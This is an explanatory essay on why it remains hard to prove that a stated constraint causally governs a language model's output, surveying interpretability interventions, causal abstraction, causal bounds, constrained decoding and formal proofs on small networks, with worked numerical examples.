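# Why mechanistic verification of language-model outputs at production scale remains an open research problem

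## What it means for a constraint to govern an output

A constraint is a stated condition that a language model's output must meet, such as answering in French, returning a valid table or not revealing a customer's account number. Companies that offer language models to the public write constraints into the instructions that precede a conversation. They can often see whether a reply meets a constraint, but it is much harder to see why it does. Mechanistic verification means using the numbers the model computes internally to establish that the output meets the constraint because the model's computation represents and uses it.

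A reply *complies* with a constraint if it satisfies the constraint for any reason. A constraint *governs* a reply if the reply satisfies it because the model's computation represents and uses the constraint, so that changing the representation changes the reply accordingly. Suppose a shop instructs its assistant to answer in French, and a customer writes in French. A French reply complies, but the assistant may have given the same reply without the instruction, since language models tend to answer in the language of the question. The shop finds out whether the instruction governed the reply when a customer writes in English. Even a thousand correct replies to French speakers would be very weak evidence of what the assistant will do then, which is why it is useful in practice to know that a constraint governs replies and not only that replies comply with it.

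Nobody has yet established the stronger claim for the ordinary traffic of a deployed model, meaning a model that serves real users, together with the software and settings around it. Explaining what that would take requires looking at how a model turns a prompt into a reply.

### How a transformer produces text

The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer holds an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each of these adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step from one layer to the next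 (leaving out some rescaling) as

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and call the running sum the residual stream. Because everything enters by addition, the vector at any layer equals the original token vector plus the contributions of all the blocks so far, and a researcher can ask what a single block put in.

Attention moves information between positions in the text. At each position, an attention head computes a query, compares it with the key at each position it can attend to, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted average of those positions' contents to the residual stream. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original size. All the numbers computed along the way are called activations. Within a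 single pass through the layers, attention is the only way an instruction at the top of a prompt can affect the position where the model produces the next word.

At that position the last layer outputs one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the total gives probabilities, and the serving software draws the next token from them. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again, until the reply ends. An instruction can therefore also affect later tokens indirectly, through the tokens already generated. Once a reply has begun with "Bonjour, votre train", the continuation in French may depend on those words and no longer directly on the instruction, so a constraint can govern the opening of a reply and have no direct effect on the rest.

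One can separate the randomness in sampling from the model. With the Gumbel-max trick, the sampler draws a noise value g(v) from a fixed distribution for every token v in the vocabulary, adds it to the logit ℓ(v), and picks the token with the largest sum. Each token is as likely to be picked as if the sampler had drawn from the model's probabilities directly. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a paper on producing altered versions of student writing, records these noise values, changes the prompt, and replays the same noise against the new logits. This gives the phrase "at a fixed seed" a precise meaning. When the noise is fixed, the reply is a fixed function of the prompt and the model, so one can compute what it would have been under another prompt.

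### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers read activations with probes. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of activations followed by a threshold, trained to distinguish, for example, prompts that demand French from prompts that do not. If it succeeds on new prompts, researchers can decode the constraint from the activations. But the probe may only be detecting a trace that the word "French" in the prompt left in the activations, and it will score well whether or not later parts of the model use that trace.

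Finding out what the model draws on requires an intervention, a deliberate change to its activations while it runs. One such intervention, ablation, removes a component's contribution. The simplest way is to set the contribution to zero, but this may push the rest of the network into a state that no ordinary text produces. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) mostly uses mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its average over a dataset. If the behaviour disappears, it needed that component. If it survives, the model may still normally use the component, because other components can compensate when it is missing.

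Patching copies activations from one run into another. A typical experiment takes a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not, and copies selected activations from the clean run into the corrupted one. With g now standing for some numerical measure of the behaviour, such as the difference between two logits, Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the recovery as

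Δ = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted)

clipped to lie between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the copied activations alone were enough to bring the whole behaviour back on that pair of prompts.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such results by computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as its example. A probe tests for association, so it can show that refusal can be decoded from a certain layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An intervention can show that changing the activations there changes the rate of refusal under the conditions tested. It leaves open whether this is *the* refusal mechanism and whether the result will hold for a new kind of attack. The top rung is the counterfactual, which concerns one particular run, such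 as whether a certain change to the activations would have produced a refusal on a prompt where the model complied with a harmful request.

Verifying a particular reply in production requires a counterfactual claim, which belongs on that top rung. Joshi and colleagues regard such claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Anyone who holds the weights and has recorded the sampling noise can rerun the same prompt with any edit they like, and the rerun shows what follows from setting certain numbers in the model to certain values. But it doesn't show that those numbers represent the constraint, and the claim that a constraint governs a reply requires evidence of both.

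### Swapping the constraint

An experiment like the following would bear on both. In the base run, a model receives a question about train times with an instruction to answer in French. In the source run, the same model receives a question about cheese with an instruction to answer in German. The experimenter then repeats the base run, but copies in from the source run only the activations hypothesized to carry the required language. If the hypothesis is right, the model should write about train times in German.

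A reply in French would mean that the copied activations have no effect or that the experimenter has picked the wrong ones. A reply about cheese would mean that the experimenter has copied too much. That is easy to do, since copying *every* activation turns the base run into the source run in any model, and the reply switches to German as predicted. So the definition has to require more than a change in the predicted direction. A constraint governs an output if some internal variable carries the constraint, if swapping the variable's value changes the output as the new value predicts, and if this holds while the topic, the wording of the instruction, the length of the prompt and anything else that should be irrelevant vary freely. It is not clear that current editing methods meet that standard. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) compared texts with the versions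 that an edited model produces from the same sampling noise, and found considerable side effects from the usual techniques.

The mathematical form of this idea is causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat both the network and the proposed explanation as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule that fixes each variable's value from the others. The network has a huge number of variables. The explanation has a handful: in the example, a required language, a topic, and a text that is about the topic and in the language. An alignment assigns to each variable of the explanation a group of the network's variables, together with a map τ that translates the group's values into the explanation's terms. Variables that match nothing in the explanation drop out. The explanation is then a constructive abstraction of the network if intervening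 first and translating afterwards always gives the same result as translating first and intervening afterwards:

τ( network on x, with I set to i ) = explanation on τ(x), with τ(I set to i)

for every input x and every intervention that has a counterpart in the explanation. This is an all-or-nothing condition, and real networks rarely satisfy it. Researchers therefore test a large sample of swaps and report how many come out right. A swap of this kind, which sets a variable in the base run to the value it takes in a source run, is an interchange intervention, and the score is the interchange intervention accuracy:

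IIA = (1/n) · Σ 1[ τ( N(b), with Z set to Z(s) ) = A(b), with V set to V(s) ]

Here N is the network, A the explanation, b and s the base and source inputs, Z the activations aligned with the variable V, and n the number of swaps. The bracket equals 1 when the network's translated output matches the explanation's output, and 0 otherwise.

A network small enough to check by hand shows why one can't replace this score with ordinary accuracy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, take two inputs, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and a network that computes their logical "and":

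h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, with "true" if this is above zero

On the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) the output is −1.80, −1.20, −0.52 and 0.08, so the network is right on every possible input. It still fails a test of the natural explanation, that h₁ stores the first input and h₂ the second. The test takes (0,1) as base and (1,1) as source, and swaps h₁. If the explanation were correct, the network would now compute "true and true", which is true. Instead, h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, and the output is −0.26, which means false. The answer differs from the prediction because h₁ mixes the two inputs.

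This network has 32 possible swaps (four bases, four sources, two variables), and its output matches the explanation's prediction in 30 of them, an accuracy of 93.75 per cent. The explanation predicts a change of output in only eight swaps, and the network's output matches in seven of those, or 87.5 per cent. A related network in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), also right on all four inputs, fails on six swaps and scores 81.25 per cent.

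Failure is not conclusive either, because a poor score under one alignment may reflect the choice of alignment more than the model. Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees gives coordinates equal to the two inputs, and every swap then comes out as the explanation predicts. The network already encoded both variables, but along directions at an angle to the individual units. Geiger and colleagues use gradient descent to search for such rotations in larger networks, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied this method to Alpaca, a language model trained to follow instructions.

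Even a perfect score leaves doubt about what the variable is. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. They found activations that behaved in every swap like a yes-or-no variable for "the first word implies the second". Closer inspection showed that these activations held the identities of the two words, and that the model had not yet computed the relation between them. The same could easily happen with constraints. Activations that seem to represent "the reply must be in French" might hold only the word "French", copied from the prompt, while another part of the network turns that word into a requirement. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation, because different explanations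 can fit the same behaviour.

The score also depends on which swaps go into it. Asiaee makes this explicit by defining the accuracy as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. If each variable has a 10 per cent chance of being part of a swap, the result concerns mild disturbances; at 50 per cent it concerns severe ones, and it is a different claim about the same network. Sampling error comes on top. The simplest bound that Asiaee gives, due to Hoeffding, requires

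n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

swaps to pin the accuracy down to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. For one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence that is about 18,400 swaps. Methods that take account of the observed variance cut the cost by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments, but no statistical method extends the result to prompts outside the stated distribution. For a deployed model the distribution of interest is whatever its users happen to type.

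### A thousand prompts, with and without the instruction

To find out whether an instruction works, most people would start by removing it and seeing what changes. Suppose a bank's assistant is instructed never to reveal an account number. The bank runs the same 1,000 customer prompts with and without the instruction, at fixed sampling seeds, and finds that 990 replies comply with it in place and 960 comply without it. How many of the 990 complied because of the instruction?

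Let B be the number of prompts for which the reply complies with the instruction when it is present but not when it is removed. Given B, the totals determine the size of every other group.

| | Complies without the instruction | Fails without the instruction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with the instruction | 990 − B | B | 990 |
| Fails with the instruction | B − 30 | 40 − B | 10 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

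Since no group can have fewer than zero members, B must be at least 30 (from the lower left cell) and at most 40 (from the cell to its right). So between 30 and 40 replies complied only because the instruction was there. If B is above 30, the instruction also did harm on some prompts, where the reply complied only without it. An instruction that mentions account numbers could well do that occasionally, by bringing them up.

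Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), study this quantity in general and call it the probability of necessity and sufficiency, the chance that the outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) restates the bounds they proved in 2000. When experimental rates are the only data, the tightest lower bound is the difference between the two success rates, 0.99 − 0.96 = 0.03, and the tightest upper bound is the smaller of the success rate with the cause and the failure rate without it, here 0.04.

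A bank that keeps the replies in pairs can do better by counting B directly, though the count depends a little on how the sampler uses its noise. The Gumbel-max method has a property that *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) calls counterfactual stability, which means that if a token was chosen in the original run and the new prompt does not lower its odds against another token, the replay cannot choose that other token instead. Another sampler with identical probabilities might lack this property and give different results for a few borderline replies. Pairing is still useful. By the Hoeffding bound, each compliance rate, as an estimate for customers in general, is uncertain by about 4.3 points at 95 per cent confidence, which is more than the three-point difference between the two rates. In pairs, at most 50 prompts show any difference, and they split 40 to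 10 at worst, which is too lopsided for chance, so the instruction has some effect.

That leaves between 950 and 960 replies that complied both times, and the experiment does not show why they did. In many of them, the customer probably asked about opening hours, so the reply would not have included an account number anyway. In some, the customer did ask for the number, but it was not in the text the model was given, so the model could not have revealed it under any instruction. Other replies had two sufficient causes for complying. For example, the developer may have trained the model to withhold financial details from anyone who has not proved who they are, in which case either the instruction or the training would have been enough alone.

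If an instruction and a trained habit are each sufficient to produce an output, removing the instruction changes nothing, so it appears irrelevant even if the model's computation fully used it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that experiments that change a cause and look for a change in the effect systematically miss causes that act simultaneously. Researchers can address this by disabling the habit through ablation before they remove or swap the instruction, but they have to know about the habit first, and there may be more than two sufficient causes.

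Even the 30 to 40 replies that did depend on the instruction may not have been governed by the constraint, because removing a sentence from a prompt changes many things, including the prompt's length and tone. A stern sentence about confidentiality might make the assistant terser about everything, and a terse reply is less likely to contain an account number. The instruction would then have caused the compliance without the model representing the constraint. Researchers could test this by copying the internal value for "revealing the number is allowed" from another run into the model, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged, and seeing whether the number comes out. The experiment also needs prompts in which the number is available and the customer asks for it, because every hypothesis predicts the same result on the opening-hours prompts.

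### Crisp constraints and vague ones

Each of these tests depends on being able to tell whether a reply complies, which is trivial for some constraints. If the reply must not contain the letter "e", a line of code can check it once someone has decided whether "E" and "é" count. The mechanism may still be unclear, because a transformer processes tokens rather than letters, so some internal variable would have to track spelling. But the prediction to test is precise. If researchers replace that variable's value with the corresponding value from a run that bans "a", the reply should start avoiding "a" and using "e" again, which they can check by counting letters.

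It is unclear whether "Give no medical advice" forbids telling someone with a headache to drink water or see a doctor, or writing a short story in which a nurse recommends aspirin. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates such semantic constraints, which concern things such as topic, tone and style, from logic constraints, which concern format, keywords and structure. Code can check logic constraints, but the paper describes semantic constraints as "inherently subjective" and uses another language model to judge them.

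Ambiguity in a constraint affects both the scoring of mechanistic tests and the search for the internal variable. The map τ has to translate the network's output into "contains medical advice" or "contains none" before anyone can score a swap. If two sensible judges disagree on eight of every hundred replies, the interchange accuracy may differ by up to eight points depending on the judge, and more swaps will not narrow that gap. The search for the variable has the same problem, because a researcher trains a probe or finds a rotation using one judge's labels. The model may have no variable that matches either judge's notion. Barez and colleagues define a concept as any distinct, reusable unit of information and point out that a network's concepts need not correspond to categories that people can name. An experimenter might find a variable that governs something close to medical advice, with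 a somewhat different boundary, and then have no agreed way to decide whether the constraint as the company wrote it governs the output. A company can reduce the problem by writing a longer and more exact rule, but it is then verifying that rule instead of the original.

### Checking the text, forcing compliance, proving which model ran

Several techniques are called language-model verification but establish something else. They are useful, and enough for many purposes, so it is worth being exact about what each one establishes.

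An output checker examines the finished text. NSVIF, a system by Su and colleagues, uses a language model to break an instruction into separate constraints and write them as a logical formula. It generates a small program to test the text against each logic constraint and asks a language model about each semantic constraint. A logic solver named Z3 then combines the results into a verdict, with an explanation of which constraint failed. Su and colleagues stress that the method makes no assumptions about the model that wrote the text. This is a strength in a general-purpose checker, but the verdict would be the same if a person had typed the reply, so it doesn't show what caused the compliance. How often models comply is a separate question that requires experiments; Su and colleagues call instruction following unreliable even in frontier models.

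Constrained decoding acts earlier, while the model is generating the reply. The serving software checks candidates for the next token against a formal description of the permitted texts and sets the probability of any token that would break the rules to zero. A model with random weights would comply just as reliably, so compliance is not evidence of a constraint at work inside the model.

Blocking tokens also changes the relative probabilities of the outputs that remain. Suppose a model opens 90 per cent of its replies with "Well" and 10 per cent with "Yes", and the constraint requires a full stop as the second and last token. Without the constraint, the model puts a full stop after "Well" 1 per cent of the time and after "Yes" every time. "Yes." therefore makes up 10 per cent of unconstrained replies and "Well." 0.9 per cent, a ratio of about eleven to one. Masking allows both openings,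 because a full stop can follow either, so the model still opens with "Well" 90 per cent of the time and is then forced to add the full stop. All the replies now comply, but 90 per cent of them are "Well.", which the unconstrained model rarely produces.

To avoid the distortion, the software would have to weight each candidate token by the probability that the unconstrained model would go on to satisfy the constraint after choosing it. When the constraint is a nondeterministic finite automaton (a set of states with permitted moves between them, which can express any regular expression), even counting the permitted continuations without weighting them is #P-complete, so nobody knows an efficient exact method. Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, use an approximation. They train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of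 text, on samples from the language model, and use it to estimate the probability that a partial text will end up satisfying the constraint. Under mild assumptions, their algorithm runs in polynomial time and samples from a distribution that is provably close to a target distribution, within an error that the user sets. A text that violates the constraint cannot appear, because the final weight is 1 for an accepted text and 0 for any other.

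This is a strong guarantee for a language model, and it covers every automaton and every permitted length. However, the theorem only bounds the distance from a target that multiplies the language model's next-token probabilities by the *hidden Markov model's* forecast. It does not bound the distance from what the language model would have written if one kept only its compliant replies. That distance depends on how well the hidden Markov model imitates the language model. The guarantee also concerns the distribution of texts, not the activations that produce them, and it applies only to constraints that one can write as an automaton, which includes "no letter e" but not "no medical advice".

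Cryptographic proof of inference shows which weights produced an output. A provider first publishes a commitment to a set of weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them. With each reply, it then supplies a proof that the output came from running the committed weights on the given prompt. A customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the computation. The proof rules out a secretly substituted cheaper model or a tampered result, and if it also covers the sampling noise, it can rule out a hand-picked sample. It doesn't explain why those weights produce that text, so a reply from the bank's assistant that reveals the account number would come with an equally valid proof. A swap experiment on a laboratory copy of a model is relevant to a customer's reply only if the same weights, prompt and settings produced that reply, which a proof of inference can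 show.

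## Proofs built from a model's mechanism

A proof built from a model's mechanism, unlike a proof of inference, starts from an explanation of how the weights work and derives a statement guaranteed to hold for every input in a specified set. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using transformers small enough that they could also check the result by running every possible input.

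### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

Each model receives four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. It has one layer with one attention head, no MLP, and 8,320 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such models from different random starting points, and on average the models answer correctly on 99.92 per cent of all sequences.

The head attends far more to large numbers than to small ones and copies what it attends to into the output. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a 40 gets roughly twelve times as much as a 38. Position in the sequence hardly matters. When the researchers zeroed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy changed by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. These findings make the explanation plausible, but they don't show how much of the model's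 accuracy it accounts for.

To find out, Gross and colleagues turned the explanation into a program. In the notation of Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, a verifier V takes the weights θ and an explanation E and returns a number that satisfies

V(θ, E) ≤ accuracy of the model with weights θ

for any weights and any explanation, including a false one. A mathematical argument, written once, shows that the program has this property. Running it on a particular model completes the proof for that model, and the number of arithmetic operations in the run serves as the length of the proof.

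A wrong explanation therefore produces a weak guarantee, never a false one, because the verifier must assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained parts of the model to whatever values would do the most damage, rather than to zero or an average.

### What understanding buys

Two proofs require no explanation of how the model works. One gives a lower bound of zero, which is valid for any accuracy. The other is brute force, which runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences (about 16.8 million) and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. An explanation is useful if it allows a proof that takes much less computation than brute force without giving a much weaker bound.

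The first reduction in computation comes from the way attention works. Take the sequence 10, 25, 40, 12. The head's output is a weighted average over the four positions, so whether some wrong answer beats 40 depends on a sum with one term for each position. The proof replaces the 10 and the 25 with two copies of whichever contributes more to the wrong answer. This can only help the wrong answer, apart from small effects of position, which the proof covers by assuming the least favourable order. If the model still answers 40 on every such simplified sequence, it must answer 40 on the original. The verifier therefore only has to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are fewer than 64³ such combinations, and the computation required falls by a factor of about four million. The bound also falls, to 95.3 per cent.

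A proof that goes below 64³ cannot examine three numbers together. It splits the computation into parts that each involve two numbers, finds the worst case for each part and adds up the results. But these worst cases may not be able to occur together. Suppose one part contributes +10 when the largest number is odd and −10 when it is even, and the other part does the reverse. The true total is always 0, but adding the separate minimums gives −20. If the second part depends mostly on the largest number, the verifier can move its average for each value of that number into the first part before finding the minimums, which gives 0 in this example. This doubles the proved accuracy with the same amount of computation.

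| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy (mean of 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Three numbers at a time | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Two at a time, with the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without it | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Two at a time, with the cheapest treatment of attention and of the last number's direct effect | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies. One of the weakest proves only that accuracy is at least 0.00034 per cent, or about 57 sequences out of 16.8 million, for models that are nearly always right. The bounds also depend on how well the explanation fits the model. Many of the proofs that need little compute assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to, and they tend to give tighter bounds for models where this is closer to true.

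Such a proof is indirect evidence that a constraint governs an output. The theorem concerns only outputs, and its strongest version, proved by brute force, contains no mechanism. The mechanism explains why a short proof works, since a verifier that skips nearly all the inputs and still proves 95 per cent accuracy must be relying on structure that the weights really have. The models also learn their rule in training, not from an instruction to find the largest number, so nobody can change the instruction to ask for the smallest and see whether the output follows.

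### Errors without structure

Even in this model, the proofs run into a problem that looks serious for larger models. The attention scores come from a 64-by-64 table, the product of four smaller matrices. One simple pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", makes up nearly all of the table and is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. Replacing the table with this pattern alone causes only a small error.

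But multiplying out the four matrices to get the table adds operations to the proof. A shorter proof would simplify each matrix first, and each simplification again causes a small error. The verifier has not computed how the four errors combine, so it has to allow for the worst case. The resulting bound on the table's error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the bound on accuracy useless. Multiplying out the matrices would show that the errors do little harm, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that multiplication.

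Gross and colleagues call these errors structureless because they look like noise and no known pattern describes them. They speculate that many networks have no short explanation for why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, this limits the whole method, since a compact proof needs a short reason for everything it skips.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general form of the calculation. Let ε be the bound on the error after a given layer, K the largest factor by which the next layer can magnify a difference in its input, and δ the new error that the explanation of that layer introduces. Then

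ε(next layer) ≤ K · ε(this layer) + δ

With K = 2 and δ = 0.01, the bound after twelve layers is about 41, more than 4,000 times the error introduced at any one layer. The real error may be tiny, but proving a tighter bound requires showing why.

### Shuffles, and a small language model

The method has worked on a few other toy networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that combine two shuffles of five objects into the single shuffle with the same effect. There are 120 shuffles, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams explained such networks in different ways, and each had evidence for its explanation.

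Wu and colleagues built a verifier for one of these explanations and another for a new explanation of their own. Each verifier first constructs an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. For every input, it then checks whether the idealized network's margin in favor of the right answer is larger than the most the real network's logits could differ from the idealized ones. If it is, the real network must also be right. Under the new explanation, the idealized network treats all inputs symmetrically, so a single run gives its margin for every input.

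Across 100 trained networks, the verifier for the new explanation took 0.75 seconds on average to produce a guarantee, against 2.20 seconds for brute force. It proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks, and proved nothing for about half. The researchers found that many of the networks in the second group deviated from the explanation in ways they could identify. The verifier for the earlier explanation proved nothing for any network.

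The original evidence for that earlier explanation came from interventions. Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network for which they knew the explanation could not hold, and the results pointed in the same direction. So the interventions could not distinguish a correct explanation from an incorrect one, but the proof could. A failed proof is less conclusive, because the verifier may rest on needlessly harsh assumptions. Wu and colleagues accept that this may have happened with the earlier explanation, which does describe real features of the weights.

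All these proofs depend on people working out the mechanism of one kind of network and writing a verifier to match. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes a way to automate this, and applies part of it to TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories with requested characteristics. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe a model's activations at many layers with a single list of features. Each feature is a direction in the activations that ideally tracks one recognisable property of the text. If people had a procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof, they could apply it to any model for which they can train a crosscoder.

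So far the procedure gives no useful bound for the whole story model, and the bound is better than trivial only within a single MLP layer. Much of the error arises because the proof treats features one at a time, although several usually feed into the same MLP unit. On average, the strongest feature accounts for only 30 per cent of a unit's input. Adding a penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations, and to 92 per cent when reconstruction was allowed to be 25 per cent less accurate. That should make proofs easier, but it has not yet produced a bound for the full model. None of the successful whole-model proofs described here concerns a network trained on ordinary text.

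### Circuits that a verifier has checked

A less ambitious aim is to prove something about a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections claimed to be responsible for a behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing the activations of all other components and checking on sample inputs that the output hardly changes. But the output may still change on inputs very close to the samples. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses neural-network verification software to rule this out over a continuous region of inputs.

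They define two properties. A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full model's output for every input within a certain distance of the samples, with the other components held at fixed values. It is patching-robust if its output on the samples stays within δ of the model's for any set of values of the other components that some input within that distance would produce. The second property is especially relevant here because it covers a whole range of interventions, while a patching experiment covers only the ones someone has tried.

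Verification software normally checks a single network, for example to see whether any input in a region leads to a forbidden output. Hadad and colleagues therefore join two copies of the model into one network. For input-robustness, the full model and the circuit receive the same input, and the forbidden output is any difference between their outputs larger than δ. For patching-robustness, the copies receive separate inputs, and the components outside the circuit take their values from the full model's run on the second input. If the software proves that the forbidden output is impossible, the circuit has the property. The search for a circuit starts with the whole model and removes components one by one, as long as the software can still prove the property.

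A circuit should also contain nothing superfluous, which is harder to define than it sounds. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six nodes and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The nodes compute

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂

where ⊕ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕. Since anything combined with itself gives 0, most of this cancels and the output is simply x₂. Four different circuits reproduce it, and each is minimal in a different sense:

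- {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} is quasi-minimal, because it has at least one node, v₁, whose removal breaks it.
- {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal, because removing any one node breaks it. Removing v₂ and v₃ together does not.
- {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal, because no smaller selection from it works.
- {v₁} is cardinally minimal, because no working circuit anywhere in the network has fewer nodes.

The last two share no nodes, although both reproduce the network on every input. A proof that a circuit is faithful and subset-minimal therefore doesn't show that it is the only candidate. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the regions, their one-by-one search ends in a subset-minimal circuit. Finding a cardinally minimal one is harder, and they mostly approximate it.

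Their experiments use image classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and a network for images from taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). They compared circuits found from samples with circuits the software certified as input-robust.

| Dataset | Sample-based circuits that were robust | Size, sample-based and certified | Time, sample-based and certified |
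|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 filters | 0.2 s and 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 neurons | 0.3 s and 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 filters | 0.1 s and 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 filters | 0.01 s and 180 s |

The certified circuits are robust by construction and only slightly larger. The more striking result is how often the ordinary ones fail under image changes that are small by the field's standards. The results for patching are similar. Between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation withstood the full range of values. Results from image classifiers alone cannot show that circuits in language models are as fragile, but if they are, a successful patching experiment is weak evidence about nearby cases.

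When a circuit in a language model is certified for a region of small changes to the input vectors, that region may contain none of the alternative prompts that matter. A slightly altered token vector usually doesn't correspond to any token, and replacing "French" with "German" substitutes a different vector rather than slightly altering the original. Images don't raise this problem because they remain images after small changes.

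*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops certificates of this local kind for attention heads. Suppose that, throughout a region around some input, a head gives one word between 50 and 90 per cent of its attention and each of two other words between 5 and 20 per cent. The shares must add up to 100 per cent and the other two words can take at most 40 between them, so the first word always gets at least 60. A claim about two heads, for example that one attends to the subject of a sentence and the other to the verb, holds throughout the region if the claim about each head does. These certificates cover only where a head attends. A head could attend to the word "French" in every case without the rest of the model using the information it takes from that word.

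### Certifying the search for a circuit

A circuit search may also return a different circuit if a researcher swaps a few prompts for equivalent ones. It is then unclear whether either circuit reflects the behaviour itself or only the chosen prompts. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by certifying the search procedure.

They delete a random selection of the examples, run the search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component that the search includes in more than a share τ of the runs is in the circuit, and one that it excludes in more than a share τ is out. For anything between, the method makes no decision, and the final circuit omits the component. If each run deletes each example with probability p, a theorem guarantees that no decision would change under any combination of up to

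r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

added, removed or replaced examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. For images, Anani and colleagues use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. The guarantee then covers a change to one example. They report guarantees for up to 59 changes, but by the formula these require deleting almost 99 per cent of the examples in every run, so they are only possible with large datasets.

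Because the method treats the search as a black box, it works on much larger models than verification software can handle. Anani and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters, on tasks such as identifying who receives the object in a sentence about two people. On three tasks, the certified circuits kept 100 per cent accuracy with 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections than the circuits from the ordinary search. On a harder version of the two-people task with unfamiliar prompts, accuracy rose from 85 to 91 per cent.

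These improvements suggest that the unstable components did not help, but the theorem guarantees only that the search gives a stable answer. A search that ignored its data and always returned the same arbitrary circuit would pass with the best possible score. Stability is worth having before anyone relies on a circuit, but showing that the circuit is correct requires separate evidence.

### From 16.8 million inputs to 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

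The model that finds the largest of four numbers has 16.8 million possible inputs, and the shuffling networks have 14,400. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible inputs. A computer testing a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶. Testing every input is therefore impossible for any model in service, and so is any proof whose length grows with the number of inputs.

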